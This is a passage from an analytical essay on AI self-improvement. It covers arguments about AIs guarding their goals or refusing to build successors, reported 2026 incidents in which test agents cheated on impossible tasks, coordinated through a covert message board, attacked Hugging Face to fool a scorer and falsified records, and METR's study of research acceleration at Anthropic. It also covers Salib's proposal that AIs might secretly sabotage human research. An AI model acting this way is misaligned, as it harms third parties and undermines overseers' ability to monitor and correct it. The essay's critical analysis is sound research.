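Drexler's answer to the economic argument is weaker, because people can remove a limit that the AI cannot, and they have more reason to do so as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes one minute to do each step of a project and a person takes ten minutes to approve it. With the approvals, the project takes 11 times as long as it would without them. If the AI becomes ten times faster and the person does not, the project takes 101 times as long. The company might then approve the steps in batches, later check only a sample, and finally drop the approvals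 because nothing has gone wrong.

In that case self-improvement erodes the architecture, even though no AI has altered it. Dividing roles and authority is technically possible, but the faster the improvement, the more a company loses by keeping them divided. It might accept that loss if its competitors had to as well.

### Why an agent might preserve its goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that self-improvement preserves part of a design, because a system that pursues a goal will judge a proposed change by the goal it has now. His example is an agent that loves books. If somebody altered it to enjoy burning them, its future self would destroy what it now tries to collect. That outcome is terrible by the agent's present standard, so it has a strong reason to prevent the alteration.

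The same reasoning protects the Gödel machine's utility function, except that the Gödel machine requires a formal proof. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that might make itself value revenge to deter attacks. But he expected most goal-pursuing systems to guard their goals closely while improving everything else.

This would help to preserve a safe design if the agent's goals are good, but an agent with bad goals has just as much reason to resist when people try to correct them. Omohundro's argument also covers only the agent's goals. An agent that values scientific discoveries has no reason to preserve its spending limit if more money would lead to more discoveries.

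An agent with a reason to preserve its goals may also not know how to do so. It might be able to build a more capable successor but be unable to ensure that the successor shares its goals. Two writers have argued that such an agent might decide not to build the successor.

### Gans's paperclip maker

In Gans's economic model, stronger agents can take everything that weaker agents own. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could use those resources, so it has a reason to acquire power. The model ranks people by strength from 0 to 1. If f(s) is what a person of strength s owns, and c(y) is the cost of reaching strength y, the AI chooses y to get the most from

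(everything owned by people weaker than y) − c(y)

Suppose everyone owns the same amount, the total is 100, and the cost of reaching strength y is 30y². At full strength (y = 1), the AI takes 100 at a cost of 30, which leaves it with 70. Any lower strength leaves it with less, so the AI takes everything.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on specialised AIs, and that becoming more powerful requires a specialist in gaining power. This specialist would be stronger than the paperclip maker, would pursue power instead of paperclips, and could use everything the paperclip maker owns. It would keep the 70 for itself. The paperclip maker therefore does better to leave the specialist switched off, for the same reason that people should hesitate to switch on the paperclip maker.

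The conclusion follows, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents improve by editing their own code, without switching on a separate specialist. A paperclip maker might also be able to build a specialist that wants paperclips as much as it does, so the two would not conflict.

### Salib's three capabilities

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, tries to avoid these assumptions in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). He argues that an AI faces much the same danger from a more capable successor as people face from AI. He uses words such as "fear" metaphorically, and his argument requires only that capable agents behave as if they had reasons.

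The AI could give its successor the same training objective, but Salib thinks this would often fail to pass on the AI's own goals. Suppose people reward an AI for making paperclips, and it learns to value bending metal because that is how it earned its rewards. It then trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting metal is more efficient and learns to value casting instead. The successor does better on the original reward but wastes metal by the first AI's values. The first AI can copy the reward, which people wrote down, but it cannot easily copy its learned goals, which are spread across billions of numbers it does not know how to read.

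An exact copy avoids this problem but may create another. If the AI has learned to value the metal it bends itself, its copy will value the metal the copy bends, and the two will compete. Salib thinks an AI would run less risk by giving itself faster hardware. But that might require building a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three capabilities: improving AI, recognising that a more capable successor could be dangerous to it, and aligning a successor with its own goals. An AI that can improve itself but cannot see the danger will go ahead. Once it sees the danger, it will stop unless it already knows how to align its successor.

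| Order in which the capabilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger on Salib's first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger comes first | Waits until it can both improve and align a successor | Low |
| Improving, recognising danger, aligning | Improves for a while, then waits | Moderate |
| Improving, aligning, recognising danger | Improves without ever pausing | High |
| Aligning comes first | Improves as soon as it can | High |

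Salib expects AIs to gain the easiest capabilities first. Most people can understand why a more capable AI might be dangerous, few can build one, and nobody has solved alignment. AIs will therefore most likely learn to recognise the danger first, then to build more capable AI, and then to align it. He predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability if AIs can influence it, which would give people time to solve alignment before AIs do.

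He adds that the orderings in which alignment comes early are less alarming than they look. They would be likely only if alignment were easier than improving AI. In that case people, who can already improve AI, should soon be able to solve alignment too.

The weak step in the argument is the assumption that an AI will avoid a danger it recognises. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 1 unit of its goal by itself. A successor that shares the goal would achieve 10 units, and one that doesn't would achieve none. Building the successor is then worth the risk whenever the chance that it shares the goal is above 10 per cent. If the developers plan to replace the AI in a few months anyway, it might expect to achieve only 0.1 units by itself, and a chance of just over 1 per cent would be enough.

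### When developers give the order

Salib's argument applies best when an AI decides for itself whether to build a successor. At AI companies today, people make that decision. Salib recognises this and warns that people could waste the pause by pushing AI to superhuman levels themselves. He also excludes narrow systems that are unaware of their own goals, since they would have no reason to refuse to improve AI. People might still use them for that, which he calls a serious danger.

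A model that does have a reason to refuse to help build its successor is in a weak position, because the company can retrain it or use another. Over time, companies will keep the models that do the work. Salib judged that GPT-4 could explain the danger of a more capable successor but was not yet very good at machine-learning research. Claude now leads some of Anthropic's research. This fits the first two steps of the order he expected, but the supervised work continues, and his argument gives little reason to think it will stop.

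A model could also resist secretly. Salib suggests that several AIs might work together to hold back human research by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. They might cooperate more easily than people do because they could inspect one another's code. He presents this as a way AIs might save people from building something worse. But AIs that could do this could also sabotage a safer replacement, and people would then have lost control of AI development without any self-improvement.

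### When the AI has nothing to protect

An AI that does not care about its own survival might still decline to build a successor. If it wants a disease cured, no matter who cures it, it has no objection to being replaced but good reason to object to a successor that would stop looking for the cure. Salib similarly notes that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a system that fully shared its priorities. His argument therefore depends on the AI having goals that extend beyond its present task, while a desire to survive would strengthen the argument but is not necessary.

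Many useful systems would have no such goals. For example, a coding service that receives a training program, makes it run faster and stops has no preference about what the next model will value. Scientist AI, as first proposed, would have no goals at all. It could estimate the chance that a redesign would make the system dangerous, but it would not try to prevent the redesign.

Gans's and Salib's arguments therefore apply least to the designs that Drexler and Bengio consider safest. An agent with lasting goals might refuse to build a successor it could not control, but a service or a predictor would help build one if asked. Only the people in charge, or limits they had placed outside the system, could prevent this.

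## What caused the misbehaviour seen so far

In 2026, AI agents that AI companies were testing broke into the computer systems of several real organisations. Each incident might have come from AI improving AI, the training objective, the way the agents were organised, or mistakes in the tests. An incident can require more than one of these causes, so finding one does not rule out the others.

### The attack on Hugging Face

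The best-documented incident is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which gives the results of six days' work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

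OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed-off environment, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent had to break into a target program through one particular weakness and was told that any other method would count as failure. But in an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks, it was impossible to break in through that weakness.

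Many agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave messages for one another in a service that OpenAI provided for downloading software. About 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

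According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task. However, they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their records for the intended method. Their written reasoning described the attack as unethical and outside their task, but they joined in anyway. This account differs from a July report in Fortune (2026), which said that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets and did not know they were hacking.

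OpenAI was not using such a scorer. The agents attacked another company to get past a check that did not exist, when they could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

### What the agents could do together

After the attack began, more than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board joined it. They specialised in different tasks, shared tools and assigned one another work. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. The investigators think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

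The investigation covered about four days of activity on the board, and nothing in it suggests that anyone improved the models during that time. The group became more capable because of how the agents organised themselves. Drexler also proposes dividing work among many AI systems, but in his scheme people decide which systems may communicate, whereas in July the agents added the connections themselves.

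Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help other agents. This is odd behaviour for a system that only pursues its own score. It may partly be because some of them had already seen the answer to their task by a forbidden route and expected the imaginary scorer to disqualify them anyway. An OpenAI researcher also pointed out that the company had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, although the investigation did not examine whether that training caused the behaviour.

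### Bengio blames the training

In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) described recent security incidents as "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". Two days later, on 11 September, he published an explanation of why agents lie, cheat and coordinate, in which he mainly blames reinforcement learning. After training ends, a model keeps acting as if rewards were still coming, and chooses actions that would have earned them. Bengio adds that larger models trained for longer search for such actions more effectively, so he expects the misbehaviour to get worse unless companies change the principles by which they train their most advanced models.

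The reward is a stand-in for what the developers want. TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026) reports that Bengio connects this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being reliable once it becomes a target. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

Suppose a training run contains 100 tasks, of which 30 are impossible by mistake. One version of a model solves half of the possible tasks and admits it couldn't solve the rest, so it scores 35. A second version is just as good at the possible tasks but also cheats on the impossible ones, which succeeds one time in ten. It scores 38, so training favours it. The effect can be larger than the three-point difference implies, because a common training method compares several attempts at the same task. The model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails,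 but if the only successful attempt cheated, it learns to cheat.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it relied on online files the agent could not open. While looking for a way around the block, the agent left a file in the software service. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May they were using this message board to help one another reach the internet. OpenAI says that the research agents that set up a new board in July had been trained while the earlier one was available. If agents that used the board scored better, training would have strengthened the habit, but the timeline alone does not prove that they did.

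Bengio presents his account as a set of hypotheses, and he allows that misbehaviour may also come from the human writing that models first learn to imitate. People write in pursuit of goals, including survival and control over their circumstances. Imitation might explain the agents' sacrifices for one another better than reward does, since human writing is full of people who help their comrades even when it harms them. The reward explanation is a better fit for the attempts to fool the scorer.

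A direct test of Bengio's diagnosis would trace the misbehaviour through the model's training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether misbehaviour comes from particular reinforcement-learning runs. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover that question, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the main model. So Bengio's diagnosis is plausible and fits much of what happened, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check it against the training.

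### The case for blaming access and configuration

Others mainly blame poor security management. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) finds significant gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

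OpenAI's own timeline supports this criticism. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents overloaded the service and took it down. Those in charge of incident response still did not understand how important the communication between agents was.

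OpenAI could therefore have prevented the attack at several points without changing how it trained the models. It also says that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. These measures are probably the best place to start for preventing the next incident quickly, because they are much easier to introduce than a new way of training AI.

But OpenAI tried a repair of this kind shortly before the attack. On 5 and 6 July it removed the agents' shared login from new work, blocked the vulnerable parts of the service and switched to a clean copy, which erased the old messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages. Closing one route didn't remove the agents' tendency to look for others. Because the repair was incomplete, this doesn't show that barriers can never work. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI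 concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

Mistakes in the tests and bad training can also reinforce each other. An impossible task is a mistake in the test, and a model trained on it can learn to cheat because honest work can't succeed. Removing impossible tasks would help, but cheating can also beat honest work on tasks that are possible but very hard, and companies need hard tasks to train capable models.

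### Anthropic's breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic blamed a "configuration error" that gave the models access to the open internet.

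This case most clearly supports the view that access and configuration caused the misbehaviour. The tests were supposed to run in fictional environments, where an attack harms nobody. If a model attacks a real company because its developers have, in effect, told it that the company is imaginary, its mistake is very different from that of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The error does not explain everything, though. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three models involved (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research prototype) each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. A model's response to such evidence probably depends partly on its training, but the models encountered the evidence in different situations, so comparing them cannot show how much.

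Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, counts six affected runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Because the review covered every run in which a model *could* have obtained internet access, this rate does not measure how often Claude would attack a real system after reaching one. In OpenAI's case too, most agents never found the message board, but most of those on it during the attack took part.

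### Models that recognise a test

Researchers may also find it harder to learn about such behaviour in advance if models recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that this recognition, called evaluation awareness, rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent over an experimental reinforcement-learning run.

Suppose a model misbehaves 10 per cent of the time when it does not recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognised 2 per cent of tests, testers would see misbehaviour in 9.8 per cent of cases. If it recognised 20.6 per cent, they would see it in 7.9 per cent. Measured misbehaviour would fall by about a fifth, but the model would be no safer in real use.

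A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test, as Anthropic's breaches suggest. Being able to tell the two apart is therefore useful, so developers cannot simply train models to ignore the difference.

The rise is better evidence about training than the 2026 incidents are, because it happened within a single run. It did not require an AI to design its successor. However, recognising a test is not misbehaviour in itself, and a rise in one experimental run may not occur in others.

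In September 2026, OpenAI said that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor. The Hugging Face investigation shows how much this could matter. Some agents had learned to falsify the record of their actions, and investigators found such falsifications, all small tests, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. But the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning, so Wijk and colleagues could tell what the attack was for. If the reasoning had also been hard to follow, they might have known that 700 agents attacked Hugging Face but not why.

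Training could make a model's reasoning harder to read, because rewards for correct answers don't depend on whether the reasoning is readable. A change in the model's design or size could also contribute.

### Where the blame falls

The table gives a judgement on each case. A cause is "major" if removing it would probably have prevented the incident or made it much smaller.

| Case | AI improving AI | Training objective | Organisation of agents | Mistakes in testing or training set-up |
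|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training runs, May 2026 | No role shown | Likely, given the agents' persistence on blocked tasks | Contributed, through the shared service | Major: accidentally impossible tasks and weak barriers |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No direct role shown | Likely, but outsiders have not traced it | Major: agents pooled discoveries and divided the work | Major: impossible tasks, weak barriers and missed warnings |
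| Anthropic's three breaches | No role shown | Possible, since the models responded differently to signs of real targets | No role shown | Major: accidental internet access |
| Rise in evaluation awareness, 2025 | No role shown | Likely, since the rise came during reinforcement learning | No role shown | Not a cause, though the rise makes tests less reliable |
| GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, 2026 | Unknown | Possible | No role shown | Not a cause, though the loss makes tests harder to interpret |

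No published report shows that strong recursion, in which an AI directs the development of its successor, played a part in any of these cases. People chose the tests, launched the agents and had the authority to stop them. Serious misbehaviour therefore does not require strong recursion, which supports the claim that today's agents are already dangerous while people direct their improvement. A ban on strong recursion alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

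The column on AI improving AI is much weaker evidence that the process is harmless. Leading companies build their models with a lot of AI help, and there are no equally capable agents built without it for comparison. AI help might have weakened the barriers, strengthened them, or let the company train models faster than its staff could secure them.

One detail of the Hugging Face case fits the worries of people who see the danger in self-improvement. Earlier agents had changed the environment in which OpenAI trained the model behind most of the attack, so a flaw may have passed from one set of agents to the next even though no AI was in charge of the training.

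The other is how the investigators worked. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and could not read them unaided, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Anthropic relies on AI in a similar way when it has Claude review Claude's work.

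A faster loop could make such problems worse. OpenAI's staff first saw the message board about six weeks before the new one started in July. In that time, a company that trained a new model every week could have put six generations through the same flawed environment. But if AI also sped up the search for flaws, the company might have repaired the environment before training the second generation.

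## How fast AI is now improving AI

A company that builds models faster than it can test them has a bigger problem if the pace keeps rising by itself. Good's argument could not establish whether the pace would keep rising this way. A simple growth model shows what that depends on, and a November 2026 study from inside Anthropic examines how much faster the company's models now improve.

### Two numbers that decide whether the loop accelerates

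In the growth model, A is the level of AI software. Doubling A means AI can do twice as much research on the same computers. In the simplest version, AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed, so research effort is proportional to A.

The first of the two numbers, λ, is the return to added effort. Doubling the effort multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The second number, β, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Researchers pick the easy improvements first, so each doubling of A also divides the pace by 2^β. Putting the two together gives

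growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

where the growth rate is the percentage by which the software improves each year.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of A multiplies the pace by 1.52 through extra effort and divides it by 1.32 because ideas become harder to find. The pace rises by about 15 per cent, so the next doubling takes only 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.2 and the third about 4.5. An infinite series of doublings would take 7.7 times as long as the first, or about 46 months, at which point A is infinite in the model. No real software can reach that point, so the model must fail before then, but it might first describe several years of very rapid progress.

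With the two values swapped, λ−β is −0.2 and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so progress slows but never stops.

| λ − β | Time for a 32-fold improvement (5 doublings) | Time for a 1,000-fold improvement (10 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23 months | 35 months |
| 0 | 30 months | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 40 months | 121 months |

Whether λ−β is above or below zero makes an enormous difference in the long run, but a difference of 17 months over the first five doublings.

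### Why computers, experiments and data matter

Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and an AI that thinks of ten times as many training methods cannot test them all on the same chips. The simple version ignores this limit because it assumes that better AI fully makes up for the lack of new computers.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so effort is proportional to the square root of their product. If computing power is fixed, doubling the labour raises effort by only 41 per cent. The λ of 0.6 then works like a λ of 0.3, which is smaller than the β of 0.4, so each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last. The same AI, with the same supply of ideas, therefore no longer produces an explosion.

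Better AI could weaken this limit by choosing more informative experiments or designing ones that need less computing power. It can do less to speed up experiments that take a long time, such as testing a training method whose benefits appear only after two months of training. Data can also run short. AI can write a program, test it and learn from the result within seconds, but finding out which business plans succeed takes as long as the businesses take to grow or fail. Some new methods may also work only in training runs larger than any before, and researchers couldn't benefit from those methods if their computing power stayed fixed.

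Real companies keep buying computers. Before AI contributed much, growth in staff and computing power offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which kept progress fairly steady. So we can't tell from a company's steady progress whether λ−β is above or below zero.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

As Sarma and colleagues pointed out in October, AI companies do not systematically report how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements come from AI's ideas. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, addresses some of these gaps for Anthropic.

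From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 of the company's staff and examined internal data on training, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It also saw test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

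METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the project's staff hold this view, but there was disagreement among them, and METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR fitted one trend to the company's models from before October 2025 and another to its models since then. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the later models include three unreleased ones, whose training finished between July and October. The later trend is 1.9 times as steep, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic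 made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used for training, did not cause the speedup after October 2025. If a company triples its training compute every year, both before and after that date, the added compute contributes to progress in both periods but cannot explain why progress is faster in the second. The finding covers only training, so a company could still have run more experiments.

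Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thinks a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that none of them explains why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the present acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without it the pace would now be about 1.18. METR describes this estimate as very uncertain and thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

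The people who reached these conclusions had not expected them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi recalls that METR's team did not foresee a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for.

### A steeper line or a jump

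The estimate of 1.9 depends on which models go into the comparison and where the lines go.

| Way of reading the scores | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, with unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's estimate for Haiku 5.5, before the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR's alternative methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 |

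Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case the real speed-up is smaller than 1.9. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison misleading.

The pseudonymous dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, worries that METR's trend lines lead readers to one interpretation of a few data points. After replotting the graph, dprkay finds that the data fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger kind of model than its predecessors, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. This matters because a larger model can cause a one-time jump without any feedback. But dprkay agrees that a jump alone does not fit the data. Most of the change in slope remains even when the jump is included.

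Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, are another possible cause. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023, apparently because of these models. They brought a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as fast as other models'. They could explain part of what METR saw if Anthropic adopted reasoning late or kept finding new ways to use it. They are less convincing as a full explanation because they appeared well before October 2025, so they had already helped raise the rate METR compares the past year with.

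The index also covers only part of what AI research needs. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caution that the speed-up may apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not to messier ones. Choosing a research direction is one of those messier tasks, so Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast at coding and hardly any faster at deciding what to try next. METR also says the estimate could be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

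A speed-up is likely, and the doubling is a reasonable central estimate. But a single step up to a faster steady rate is weaker evidence for the explosion the growth model predicts than a rate that keeps rising, and one year of scores is not enough to distinguish the two well.

### Why researchers may be ten times as fast

Doubling a company's progress may take much more than doubling the work its researchers do. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence, tries to calculate how much more.

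AI improves through better methods and larger training runs. If each used to supply half of the growth, and the total doubles while the contribution from larger runs stays the same, the contribution from better methods has to triple. If methods supplied two thirds of the growth at first, their contribution has to rise to two and a half times its earlier level. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. Finding methods also takes experiments, and progress on methods grows only with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by the square of that range, or four to nine times.

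A company that finds the easy improvements in half the time also reaches the hard ones sooner, so AI has to add more and more labour just to maintain the faster pace. Cotra therefore guesses that researchers at Anthropic now work as if AI had sped them up about tenfold.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar number, estimating on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and making individuals more productive does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Cotra's tenfold figure follows from assumptions about how much labour and experiments matter, so it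 cannot confirm the polls either.

Anthropic estimates that Claude leads about a quarter of its model research and development. If Claude did that quarter instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only a third faster. For research to go twice as fast, people would also have to do the other three quarters one and a half times as fast, so most of the benefit would have to come from helping people with work they still lead. This rough calculation treats shares of work as shares of time, which errs toward overstating Claude's contribution. Staff also told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them and that fully autonomous contributions are still a smaller part, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

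### What Anthropic hid and what it disclosed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR accepts that the public now has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and give others a roadmap for going faster, increasing the danger METR worries about. He also said that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions, that many of them matched his, and that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

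His argument about a roadmap is reasonable, since a list of the methods that worked would help competitors. But withholding this information prevents outsiders from examining the evidence they most need for the growth model. thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would show to what extent further progress depends on computing power, experiments or data. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding changed several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in that conclusion.

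Anthropic's earlier disclosures also give some reason to want an outside check. Its public risk report in August said that AI was making the company's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally correct for 1.97, but it gives readers the wrong impression of how close the company was.

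A doubling in the rate of progress matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. By then, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

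In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, but did not find that progress had doubled. In early November, the company stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. METR had also faulted the company's reasoning on the subject in May, when it judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that this risk was very low (METR, 2026).

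Some suspicion of financial motives is also fair. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest such offering ever. Investors may well like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast as before. But Anthropic's public August report understated the speed-up, and crossing the threshold brings expensive obligations, so the company has reasons to prefer either a high or a low number. METR is funded by donations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though it needs the companies' permission for such studies.

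### Whether the loop will keep accelerating

If AI has roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic, a better AI might speed it up further. Cotra finds that naively extrapolating this compounding speedup leads to superintelligence within a year.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less sure. He breaks the loop into three steps: better AI does more research work, that work adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's results persuaded him that the first step is much stronger than he had thought, because a moderate improvement in the models greatly increased the work they could do.

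Computing power could limit progress at the second step. Davidson had seen economists endorse a strong version of this view, in which extra labour makes little difference unless computing power also grows faster. He thinks the doubled pace rules that version out, since labour accelerated and computing power did not. But computing power could still become a limit once AI has increased labour much further, which he always considered more likely. The third step looks only a little stronger to him. Some recent progress, for instance through reinforcement learning, came more easily than expected, which suggests that a given amount of effort achieves more than he had assumed.

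Davidson concludes that the loop could speed up or slow down once AI does all the research. This seems a better reading of the evidence than a naive extrapolation, because part of the present speed-up comes from researchers' one-time change from little AI help to a great deal of it. A company that hires thousands of people in a single year also speeds up, but it slows down again as ideas get harder to find unless it keeps hiring. An acceleration that lasts several years without faster growth in computing power would be much better evidence that λ−β is above zero.

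Davidson adds that even if the loop did not keep accelerating, fully automating AI research would still make progress two to three times as fast, and society could not cope with that.

### What a slower loop would change

People still direct Anthropic's research, so the doubling is a result of weak recursion. Nobody has shown strong recursion at the company, and evidence that AI assists people well does not show that it could replace them. Weak recursion still matters for safety, because at twice the pace a company has half as long to assess each model before the next one arrives. This weakens the reassurance Ball finds in the long history of people using tools to make better tools.

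Slow improvement would not by itself make a dangerous architecture safe. If an agent 32 times as capable as today's would try to escape its developers' control, a loop that slows down reaches that level 17 months later than one that speeds up in the growth model. The delay is close to the year or two that Amodei asked for, and it could be very valuable if researchers use it to learn what is wrong with the agent and how to train a different one. If they instead sell the agent and give it more access, they will face the same danger when more of the economy depends on the agent.

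Some dangers hardly depend on how fast AI improves. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI systems doing research inside companies already have the kind of access trusted employees have, including to the most sensitive code and models. An attacker who took over one of these systems could subtly influence the models the company builds next. A single altered training run might be enough, even if the company's models were improving no faster than in 2024.

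## Rules on the process compared with rules on the architecture

To act on either danger, a government needs a rule that companies can follow and inspectors can check. Most rules proposed so far apply to the process of self-improvement. They vary widely in scope, and several would not require today's AI companies to change anything they do.

### Proposals that reach only strong recursion

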